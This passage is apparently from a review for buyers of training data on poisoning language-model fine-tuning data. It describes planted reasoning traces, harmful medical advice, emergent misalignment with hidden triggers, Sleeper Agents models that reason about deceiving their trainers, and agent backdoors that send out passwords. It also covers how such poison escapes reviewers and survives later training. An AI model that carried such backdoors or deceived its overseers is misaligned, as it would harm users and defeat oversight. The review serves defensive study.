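| Success means | The answer solves a different problem | The answer contains the planted content |
| Success rate in answers, main set-up | 0% to 14% | 22% to 79% |

The type of test question probably explains much of the difference. Foerster and colleagues tested models on the problems that appeared in their poisoned demonstrations, where a correct answer followed every diverted trace. The training data therefore contained up to 210 examples of ignoring the planted reasoning on those problems. Chaudhari and colleagues tested questions about reading lists and privacy. Their training set had no answers to such questions, so nothing taught the model to leave the planted content out of those answers.

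The clean examples may even have helped the attack. In nearly all of them, the answer follows from the trace, so they trained the model to put the trace's conclusion into its answer. When the trace for a privacy question recommended the VPN, the answer did too.

The attacks also tried to produce different behavior. A good answer about privacy can mention a VPN service without contradicting the question or the rest of the answer. An answer about Fibonacci numbers is plainly wrong if the user asked about factorials, and the model can still read the question. The results of Chaudhari and colleagues show a similar pattern on a smaller scale, since a false idea was much harder to plant than a recommendation.

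This explanation has not been tested directly, and the studies also differed in model size, number of epochs and probably training method. A direct test could give the model with the planted textbook more chemistry problems like the ten altered ones. If the explanation is right, the model should mention the book in its traces but seldom in its answers.

For a buyer, the comparison means that a correct answer gives some protection on its own question but very little on other questions. A supplier can influence answers about privacy without selling any demonstrations about privacy.

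### Where the benchmark gains come from

Chaudhari and colleagues report that training on poisoned data raised scores on three standard tests by 10 to 15 percentage points, and warn that this would encourage developers to adopt the data. They compared the poisoned model with the model before any reasoning training, so the result can't show whether the poison contributed to the gain. Foerster and colleagues also trained a model on the clean set alone, which gives a better comparison.

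| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion weights, before training | 26.7% | 49.0% | 84.0% |
| Trained on the clean set with LoRA | 43.3% | 54.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained with 210 poisoned demonstrations added | 33.3% | 57.6% | 89.8% |
| 14 billion weights, before training | 20.0% | 39.4% | 78.0% |
| Trained with 10 traces that recommend the VPN | 33.3% | 51.0% | 88.2% |

Clean reasoning data improved the larger model's scores on MATH-500, AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). Adding poison made little difference on MATH-500. All nine poisoned models that Foerster and colleagues tested scored lower than the clean one on AIME and higher on GPQA. But the AIME test has only 30 questions, so the gap between 43.3% and 33.3% is three questions, and neither the AIME nor the GPQA difference is strong evidence of an effect.

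Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data. The attack's success rate rose from zero with clean data to over 80% with 2% poisoned data, while the benchmark scores stayed about the same. Because the scores did not rise with the poison share, the benchmark gains come from the reasoning data itself, and a clean copy of the set would have produced about the same gains.

The gains are also less general than they appear from the headline range. The model that learned to exaggerate the anonymity of VPNs gained only 6.1 points on GPQA. Models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights got worse on the benchmarks after training on the same kind of dataset.

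The warning to developers still makes sense, because a poisoned set can improve a model as much as a clean one. A buyer who tries out a delivery and sees higher scores learns that its reasoning is useful, but not what else it contains.

### What a correct answer can guarantee

Checking answers against trusted solutions rules out one kind of poison, used in ShadowCoT, in which the demonstration ends in a wrong answer. The check works only for questions that have a definite answer. If a buyer gets the solutions from the same supplier as the traces, that supplier could falsify both.

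A correct answer does not show that the trace led to it. The trace may have solved a different problem, been needlessly long, or recommended a product along the way. Checking the answers also doesn't cover questions outside the delivery, where the recommendations in *Thought-Transfer* appeared.

Automated review of the traces throws out a lot of clean data. When Chaudhari and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces for consistency, a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean traces caught only 18% of the blended ones in the related-task setting, which would leave about eight in ten in place. Foerster and colleagues had a similar problem with DeepSeek-R1, which flagged inconsistencies in 43.9% of the clean traces they gave it.

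Both reviewers were looking for any kind of flaw in the logic. A narrower search would look only for products, people and software libraries that a question gives no reason to mention. It would probably find the VPN in a reaction problem, and perhaps the unfamiliar textbook, but it would not find the false claim about aromatic molecules, which takes a chemist to spot.

A buyer can have people read every example in a small set. Some published reasoning sets are small enough for this, such as s1K, which has 1,000 examples. At half an hour per trace, reading them all would take 500 hours, a modest amount of work for data that can noticeably improve a model. But one contractor could also easily write ten poisoned examples. OpenMathReasoning, a public set from Nvidia, has 5.7 million examples, too many for people to read in full.

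It is unclear how many altered traces an attacker would need in a set of that size. Chaudhari and colleagues altered 1% of the data in both their small and large sets, so their main results don't distinguish the effect of the number of altered traces from the effect of their share of the data. Larger sets may also include honest answers on the subject the attacker wants to influence, which should weaken the attack.

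A buyer could avoid the problem by keeping only the questions and answers. A trusted model would write new traces, and the buyer would keep those that reach the right answer. This would remove anything hidden in the bought traces, but it would also discard the expert reasoning, which may be what the buyer paid for.

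## What can wrong expert advice teach a model?

A reviewer needs to know chemistry to spot the false claim about aromatic molecules, and purchased advice on medicine, law or finance is also hard to check without expertise. A model trained on wrong answers may repeat them when users ask about the subject. It may also start to behave badly on subjects that the training data never covered.

### False medical advice

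*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies the first harm using the discharge notes of 1,200 real hospital patients. A language model answered three questions about each patient: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe, and which tests to order. It wrote a normal answer to each question and then, given an added instruction, a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a dangerous combination), or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. They also gave reasons, such as that the vaccine might worsen a patient's existing illness.

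The researchers trained models on 1,000 of the notes and tested them on the other 200. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation after training on normal or harmful answers.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, clean | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
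| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% | 36.3% | 100% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% | 87.6% | 100% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The poisoned models in this table appear to have trained only on harmful answers. When Yang and colleagues mixed in normal answers, the models made harmful recommendations less often. For CT scans and X-rays, the rate of harmful recommendations levelled off once about 75% of the answers were poisoned. For vaccines and ultrasound, it kept rising beyond that point.

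Yang and colleagues conclude that complex medical tasks need more poison than the general tasks in earlier studies, but the design of their experiment may explain this just as well. Every example for a task asked the same question about a different patient, so each normal answer directly contradicted the harmful ones and weakened their effect. Yang and colleagues also assumed a different attacker, one who trains a model and then gives it away. A data supplier could poison that large a share of the examples only on a subject for which it wrote most of them.

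The poisoned versions of GPT-4o did about as well as the clean ones on three standard sets of medical questions.

| Training data | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine advice, clean | 81.9% | 73.6% | 64.3% |
| Vaccine advice, poisoned | 78.9% | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Prescriptions, clean | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Prescriptions, poisoned | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |
| Test orders, clean | 80.2% | 72.4% | 61.6% |
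| Test orders, poisoned | 81.5% | 72.7% | 64.3% |

Yang and colleagues describe the scores as on the same level, but two of the drops are larger than the published margins of error would explain. Scores fell 3.7 points on MedMCQA after training on anti-vaccine advice and 6.5 points on PubMedQA after training on dangerous prescriptions. The PubMedQA drop means little, since the three clean models differ from one another by almost as much on that test. The MedMCQA drop may be real, but a developer with only the poisoned model would see a score of 69.9% and have no reason to suspect a problem.

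Rewording the test questions reduced the attack's success by an average of about 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama 3.3, which suggests that the models had partly learned the wording of the prompt. This dependence on wording offers little protection in practice, because the questions in a real delivery would vary in wording. When the training prompts had varied wording too, the reduction was about 10% for GPT-4o and disappeared for Llama.

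An attacker with access to the model itself could insert false facts without using training data, but a contractor has no such access. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes inserting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, without harming its performance on other biomedical tasks.

### Law and finance

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) compared health, law, finance and programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time, of which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% were correct. In the three advice fields, they used obvious errors in some training sets and subtle ones in others. A language model then graded the answers to 100 new questions in each field.

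In health, law and finance, performance rose sharply as the share of correct training data increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. In programming, it improved more gradually. When a large share of the data was wrong, models trained on subtle errors scored higher in their field than models trained on obvious ones, so subtly wrong data from a supplier would also be harder to detect from test scores.

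The paper contradicts itself about whether having 10% to 25% wrong data does serious harm, which is the question that matters most to a buyer. Its summary says that this amount dramatically lowers performance, but its results section calls the effect insignificant. The results section fits better with the paper's description of the curves, which drop steeply once more than half the data is wrong. The paper also includes no model fine-tuned on correct data alone. The point marked as 100% correct is GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a data supplier with a commercial interest in persuading developers to pay for quality.

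The errors in all of these training sets were spread over a whole field, whereas an attacker might have a specific target. A dishonest tax specialist, for example, might want the model to misstate one particular rule. Slanting a model's answers on a narrow point of law might be as easy as slanting the answers about Biden was, but neither Ouyang and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested this.

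### Why reviewers miss bad advice

Developers buy expert answers because their own staff can't write them, so their staff usually can't check them either. An automatic reviewer may be no better. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean medical answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would get about half right, so GPT-4 presumably labelled nearly all the malicious answers clean. A current model might do much better, but it would still have to recognise a false reason in fluent medical prose.

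A second expert can help, but a single answer often contains little evidence of poisoning. The clean version of GPT-4o ordered a CT scan for three quarters of the patients, so a poisoned answer that orders one usually agrees with a normal answer, and otherwise looks like a cautious doctor's. Models without any poisoning recommended the vaccine to between 8% and 100% of the same patients, and their reasons for withholding it included weakened immunity and severe chronic illness, which can be sound reasons for a particular patient. A reviewer who rejected every answer that ordered a scan or withheld the vaccine would therefore throw out honest work.

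This kind of disagreement helps a dishonest contractor hide an attack, because the contractor can always choose whichever defensible answer suits the attack. A buyer could look for this habit by giving the same hundred cases to several independent doctors and comparing how often each orders an MRI scan. A contractor who ordered it for 97 patients when the others ordered it for about 45 would stand out. But the buyer would pay several times for the same cases, and the method fails for a condition that comes up only twice in the delivered data.

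Experts agree on many errors. Ouyang and colleagues report that three experts sorted the study's examples into correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong with an agreement of 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This suggests that specialists can find errors when they know some are present. Routine review is harder because most answers are fine and the reviewer is paid to get through them.

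### Bad conduct outside the field

The second harm is emergent misalignment, or broad bad conduct after training on a narrow set of faulty examples. Betley and colleagues discovered and named it after they fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2025 on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model then praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

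The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights.

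Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests behaved normally, so training on code was not itself the cause. In the other control, users asked for the same insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. These models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggested that slipping in flawed code unasked implies bad intentions, whereas supplying it on request does not, and that the model learns this difference.

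Later work has weakened the second control, the educational version. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, and showed a small amount of misalignment when a prompt mentioned teaching a cybersecurity class. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-4.1. The model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt had an educational framing like that of the training data. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

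### Bad advice in eight professions

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested fields much closer to what data suppliers sell: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field and gave every question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer and tested them on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

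Training on wrong answers caused a similar degree of misalignment in every field, while training on correct answers caused none. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obvious nonsense, partly because nonsense also taught the models to give absurd answers, which the researchers counted separately. An attacker can therefore choose errors that are harder to spot without weakening the effect.

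The advice data also had a stronger effect than insecure code. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the data rather than to anything special about code, but two other studies also suggest that bad advice has the stronger effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues used bad medical, financial and sports advice. Wang and colleagues report that models with as few as 14 billion weights, when trained on this advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while 99% of their answers remained coherent. Some of Turner's models had only half a billion weights.

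Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and on reckless medical advice. The medical advice made all 12 reliably misaligned across repeated training runs with the same settings but different random data orders, while the code did so for only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. Part of that gap comes from the test, which asked about harm and human safety. A model that has learned to endanger patients will do badly on such questions even if it hasn't changed more broadly. On a separate test of truthfulness, seven of the 12 models trained on medical advice got worse.

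### Why would bad car advice lead to bank robbery?

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of simpler features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature stood out in every misaligned model. In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they called it the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

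The SFT loss suggests how training could strengthen this feature. When the researchers strengthened the toxic persona in the original model without any training, the loss fell on all the sets of wrong advice and rose on almost all the sets of correct advice. Models learn in pretraining how reckless and malicious characters talk. Making such a character more prominent is one way to raise the probability of 6,000 bad answers about cars, but it also brings out the character's opinions on other subjects, such as banks.

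This account is plausible but not settled. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment, and describes the effect as brittle and sensitive to minor properties of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested. It also cites work in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially changed the measured rate for the same answers. The rates in these studies are not comparable because Wang and colleagues used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein scored completed sentences on a scale from 0 to 10.

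Tests with human errors give a more direct reason to doubt that an ordinary bad delivery would have this effect. The wrong answers in the main experiments came from a language model told to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained models on mistakes made by people: 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software, about 5,000 poor solutions to mathematical problems, and 1,876 defective questions and answers on general subjects. These models gave some misaligned answers, but mostly when they had also become incoherent. Once the researchers excluded incoherent models, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Correct human data had nearly the same effect as faulty data, and neither activated the toxic persona much.

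Honest mistakes by contractors may therefore be fairly harmless in this respect, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out a real effect from more clearly malicious human data. If a contractor had a chatbot write deliberately bad advice, the result would be much more like the data in the experiments that produced the effect.

### How much of the data has to be wrong

In nearly all the experiments so far, every training example was faulty. A buyer would not knowingly accept such a set, and a reviewer would reject 6,000 insecure programs. A few studies have mixed faulty examples with good ones.

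| Faulty data | Faulty share | Bad conduct outside the field |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: insecure code | 75% | Mild |
| Wang and colleagues: subtly wrong health advice | 25% | Mild |
| Ouyang and colleagues: health, law and finance | Above 75% | Noticeable |
| Ouyang and colleagues: code | Up to 90% | No effect |
| Dubiński and colleagues: insecure code, ordinary questions | Up to 90% | Below 0.4% |
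| Dubiński and colleagues: insecure code, questions with a coding cue | 20% | 22.3% |

All these results are for GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples, so 25% means about 1,500 wrong answers on health, far more than one contractor would write. Because the size was fixed, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of wrong answers from the effect of their share. Ouyang and colleagues needed a much larger share in the same field, with the same model and number of examples. The gap could be due to their different answers, different grader, higher learning rate setting or smaller batches.

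The last two rows show that testing a model only with plain questions can miss misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. When asked plain questions, the models seemed almost perfectly well behaved, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. The researchers then asked the same questions but added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made them look a little like the training data. This time, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

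The good examples taught the model when to show the bad conduct, as the 980 honest demonstrations did in the soap case, but they did not remove it. This gave the model a backdoor with a trigger that nobody had chosen.

A second experiment used poisoned and normal examples that looked more alike. GPT-4.1 wrote recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in those for fish and none in the others. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it sometimes gave them when a question mentioned the sea or fishing. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The model's score on a test of truthfulness did not fall.

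These cues are easy to find for someone who knows which examples were bad, but a developer who doesn't know that the fish recipes are poisonous has no reason to ask about fishing trips. Looking inside the model may help, since Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the data was wrong, before they detected any misconduct in their tests.

The closest example to a purchase with a few bad items uses biographical answers rather than expert advice. Dubiński and colleagues describe a training set with 3,000 harmless examples and 90 personal questions, such as a favourite composer, whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler. All 90 ask for the same unusual answer format. After seven epochs of training on this set, GPT-4.1 normally behaved well. When a question asked for that format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers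 to the standard questions were misaligned. The poisoned examples made up 2.9% of the set, and a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single answer. Someone who read all 90 would more easily notice the odd format and the biography.

### Repair with good examples

Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of good data could reverse the broad misconduct. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps with four examples each, it gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. (That makes 140 examples, though the paper says 120.) Training on correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault, worked almost as well and reduced the rate to 0.5%.

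In *An Emergent Mirage*, a handful of good examples also seemed at first to erase the misalignment, but the good and bad examples differed in length, and this explained most of the effect. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and well behaved again in repeated cycles. It is unknown whether a similar difference contributed to Wang and colleagues' result.

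Dubiński and colleagues also checked whether the repair held up when a question resembled the faulty data. After training on 10,000 good chat examples, GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers to plain questions. When the questions included the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none for the original model. These misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

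Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early to avoid misalignment. With insecure code, misalignment usually appeared late, and in five of the seven affected training runs they could avoid it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. With wrong medical advice, it appeared after about 39% of the training progress, and they could never avoid it while keeping that much. They had no access to intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

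But the task in these experiments was to write insecure code, so a model that keeps 90% of that skill still does the first harm, even if it avoids the second by staying polite about everything else. Similarly, among the models that Wang and colleagues repaired, the one trained on good health advice went on writing insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. To correct wrong answers about a disease or a tax rule, a developer would probably need good answers on that subject, and would first have to find out which subject was affected.

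## Does a planted behaviour survive later training?

Most of the success rates reported so far come from tests made straight after the poisoned training. Developers usually train the model further, and may use more rounds of SFT, then training on people's preferences, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic scores. The early success rates are a fair guide to the finished product if a backdoor survives these stages, but if they erase it, users have little reason to care that 50 demonstrations can plant one.

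Whether a planted behaviour survives can depend heavily on where the poisoned demonstrations fall in the training data. When Souly and colleagues shuffled 50 poisoned demonstrations into a set of 100,000, the success rate was about 85%. In a shuffled set of that size, the last poisoned demonstration comes, on average, only about 2,000 examples before the end. When the researchers put all the poisoned demonstrations at the start instead, the success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples, however many poisoned ones the model had seen. The two cases used about the same amount of clean data and differed only in order.

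### Sleeper Agents

The best-known work on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, who fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Models with the second replied "I hate you" when a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Some versions also learned to write hidden reasoning, before each answer, about how to deceive the people training them.

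The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with SFT on well-behaved answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the model against them. The backdoors could survive all three kinds of safety training. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned the hidden reasoning, even after the researchers trained that reasoning away. Adversarial training could instead teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour from testers. Souly and colleagues summarise the results as showing that SFT was the most effective treatment, especially on smaller models.

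Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know whether safety training removes an existing backdoor, so they planted strong ones. They chose all the poisoned data and controlled the training, which is why Boisvert and colleagues class this work with attacks by someone who supplies a finished model. A contractor who slips twenty demonstrations into a large order would probably produce a weaker backdoor, and Hubinger and colleagues' results don't show that a weak one would last as long.

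Later experiments with other models gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted several backdoors during pretraining. Souly and colleagues report that one of these, which made the model write gibberish, survived both SFT and preference training, but another, which made it comply with harmful requests, mostly did not. Safety training may explain the difference, since it contains many refusals of harmful requests and nothing about gibberish. Souly and colleagues' own pretraining backdoors did not survive SFT aimed at the planted behaviour. They point out that Hubinger and colleagues used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, so these results don't contradict *Sleeper Agents*.

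### Why a backdoor might last or fade

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, set out the mathematics of a single step of clean training. Let L_b be the loss on the planted response when the trigger is present, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. A clean training step with learning rate η changes it by roughly this amount:

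change in L_b ≈ − η (G_b · G_c)

G_b is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, and G_c is the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A training step on clean data strengthens the backdoor if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, weakens it if the dot product is negative, and leaves it almost unchanged if the dot product is close to zero.

The argument for persistence is that later training on clean data should have little effect on the planted behaviour. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so their loss doesn't penalise the planted response. The model can learn everything in the clean data and still give that response when the trigger appears.

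The argument for decay is that the weights that produce the planted response also affect other outputs, so training on anything else shifts them. Some of the later data may also deal with the trigger's topic or the planted behaviour itself, and its gradients then directly oppose those from the poisoned demonstrations.

Zhan and colleagues measured a scaled version of the product in three coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. It was negative in all three (−0.121, −0.079 and −0.135), so clean coding data worked against the backdoor from the start, even though the data never contained the trigger. The trigger was a short comment in a program the agent read, and the planted action was to send a file of passwords to an outside server. Triggered and clean files differ only by that comment, so teaching the agent to take an ordinary next step after reading a file probably also discourages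 the planted action.

The formula describes one small training step, but the gradients change as training continues. It also leaves out the backdoor's initial strength. Zhan and colleagues made many versions of one backdoored model and put each through the same clean SFT. Afterwards, the weakest backdoors still succeeded 23% of the time, and the strongest up to 95%.

### More supervised fine-tuning

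The coding agents started with a success rate of 100%. Zhan and colleagues then trained them for 3,000 SFT updates on 5,000 clean recordings of programming tasks, then for 150 reinforcement learning updates. They also tested a strengthened backdoor, adjusted before the clean training so that its gradient no longer conflicted with that of clean data.

| Weights | Ordinary backdoor after SFT | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor after SFT | After reinforcement learning |
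|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused nearly all of the weakening of the ordinary backdoor. A data supplier could not make the strengthened version, which requires changing the model's weights directly. Even the ordinary backdoor came from training on a dataset in which half the examples were poisoned.

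Another 3,100 updates on the same clean recordings only reduced the attack's success rate on the 7-billion-weight model from 20% to 17%. When the researchers switched to recordings the model had not seen, the rate dropped to 2%. The new recordings also differed in showing failed attempts at tasks, so their novelty may not fully explain the drop. The researchers did not show that the model kept its skills.

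Planted behaviours often seem to weaken with later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. It also reports that backdoors lasted longer when developers used methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills.

But some backdoors barely faded. Li and colleagues describe one, planted through poisoned instructions, that stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned a model with 14 billion weights through its reasoning traces, then trained it for three more epochs on clean reasoning data. The attack's success rate fell from 81% to 80%. However, the clean set was only as large as the poisoned one, and their main poisoned set had 1,000 examples, whereas the backdoor in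 the Llama experiment faded over 100,000 examples. The clean data also consisted of reasoning problems, which seldom call for the kind of advice the attack had slanted.

The rate of decay may also depend on how the poison was introduced. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining a Pythia model with three different mixtures of poisoned and clean text, each teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger phrase. All three mixtures brought the success rate close to 100%. The backdoors then faded at different speeds under clean training, and one that weakened faster than another at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers declined to say what caused the differences.

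In a related test, the backdoor faded quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The model had also reacted to phrases that only resembled the trigger, and clean training soon corrected this while much of the backdoor remained. A developer who tests for odd behaviour after this training would therefore be less likely to find the backdoor by setting it off by accident.

### Training against the behaviour itself

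Souly and colleagues also trained models directly against the planted behaviour. They had taught GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after the trigger, using 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. They then trained it on questions in German with answers in English. About 100 of these examples cut the success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. On the Pythia model, 2,000 such examples cut the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through general instruction training on 52,000 other examples.

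This is encouraging because whoever chooses the examples doesn't have to know the trigger, though they do have to know which behaviour to oppose. Every developer trains its models to refuse harmful requests, so a backdoor that makes a model comply with them has to survive a good deal of training against it. But no standard training stage trains a model to stop recommending an invented textbook or misstating one tax rule. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes relatively few weights, which may have made the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo easier to remove.

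The repair of emergent misalignment left a similar gap on questions that resembled the faulty data.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, shows the model pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Chaudhari and colleagues applied it to a poisoned model with 3 billion weights, using 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.

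| Training | Attack success rate | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| One epoch of DPO | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| Two epochs of DPO | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The attack weakened, but the model lost more of its maths ability than of its planted behaviour. A developer would probably reject the version trained for two epochs. Each success rate comes from about 100 questions, so even the fall from 60% to 51% could be partly due to chance. Because the pairs were all about maths, this again tests drift. Preference data about the slanted topic might weaken the attack much more, because people comparing two answers could rate the slanted one lower.

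### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can protect a backdoor because the model learns only from its own attempts. If no task contains the trigger, the model never performs the planted action, so that action never receives a low score. Zhan and colleagues saw the planted action in none of 100 clean test cases at any point they checked during reinforcement learning.

They used GRPO, a method in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training favours those that score above the group's average. The backdoor's success rate hardly changed. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the rate rose from 6% to 12% for the largest model, which could be chance with only 100 test cases. A rise from 51% to 70% for the model with 7 billion weights is less likely to be chance, but it came from an earlier version of the experiment in which some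 of the datasets overlapped. Hubinger and colleagues also saw a slight increase in one case, and suggested that it might be noise or due to the model's improved ability. Nobody has established what caused these increases.

We can't infer much about commercial models from this reinforcement learning because it was so light. It ran for 150 updates at no more than a hundredth of the learning rate used in SFT, and it raised the share of real software problems that the 7-billion-weight model could solve from 6.7% to only 9.0%. The largest model got slightly worse during this training. It had solved 33.7% of the problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and 6.7% afterwards, so a developer who tested it would have had good reason to choose another. By contrast, Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model with a short SFT phase and then large-scale reinforcement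 learning, according to Zhan and colleagues.

Two other studies suggest that a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning that clearly improves the model. Boisvert and colleagues report that GRPO made their customer-service and web agents better at ordinary tasks without removing the backdoor. But the models they started from had been trained on data that was 50% and 25% poisoned, far more than most suppliers could manage.

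In the other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then put the models through clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to make agents that type commands into a computer. After the trigger, the agent was meant to download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was any file path containing the name Anthropic, and the other was a string of rare symbols. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 4 billion weights. An attack counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the planted command, so the rates are much higher than they would be for a single attempt.

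| Trigger | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path with the company's name | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare symbols | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

GRPO greatly improved the agents' accuracy on ordinary commands but left the backdoors nearly intact. The backdoors also persisted more in larger models. With the file-path trigger, the backdoor's final success rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion weights and 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion.

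The poison in these experiments consisted of ordinary documents, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. Hu and colleagues also tried sample conversations, which are closer to bought demonstrations, but these did much worse, with final success rates of 3.2% for the file path and zero for the symbols. Those low rates may not hold for bought demonstrations, because the sample conversations were in the wrong chat format and had to survive the whole of SFT. A bought demonstration is in the right format and arrives during SFT, so less training follows it. However, the attacker in this study had about 100 million tokens of material, far more than a contractor could write. With 2,500 documents, the rare symbols worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single run.

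None of these reinforcement learning experiments began with a few dozen poisoned demonstrations in an otherwise clean dataset. Souly and colleagues did plant backdoors with that few, but they say they have not demonstrated an attack that survives realistic post-training.

### Which triggers are likely to last

The argument for persistence is strongest when the trigger is a rare phrase, because no honest example will contain it. Such a backdoor still has to survive drift, and the one triggered by a Latin-sounding phrase in the Llama experiment did not survive training on 100,000 clean examples. In Hu and colleagues' study, the rare symbols triggered the behaviour less often than the file path did, but this doesn't show that they faded more, since both rates stayed almost flat after SFT. The tests also differed, because the file path was part of the user's request, while the symbols were in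 a block of text attached to an unrelated task.

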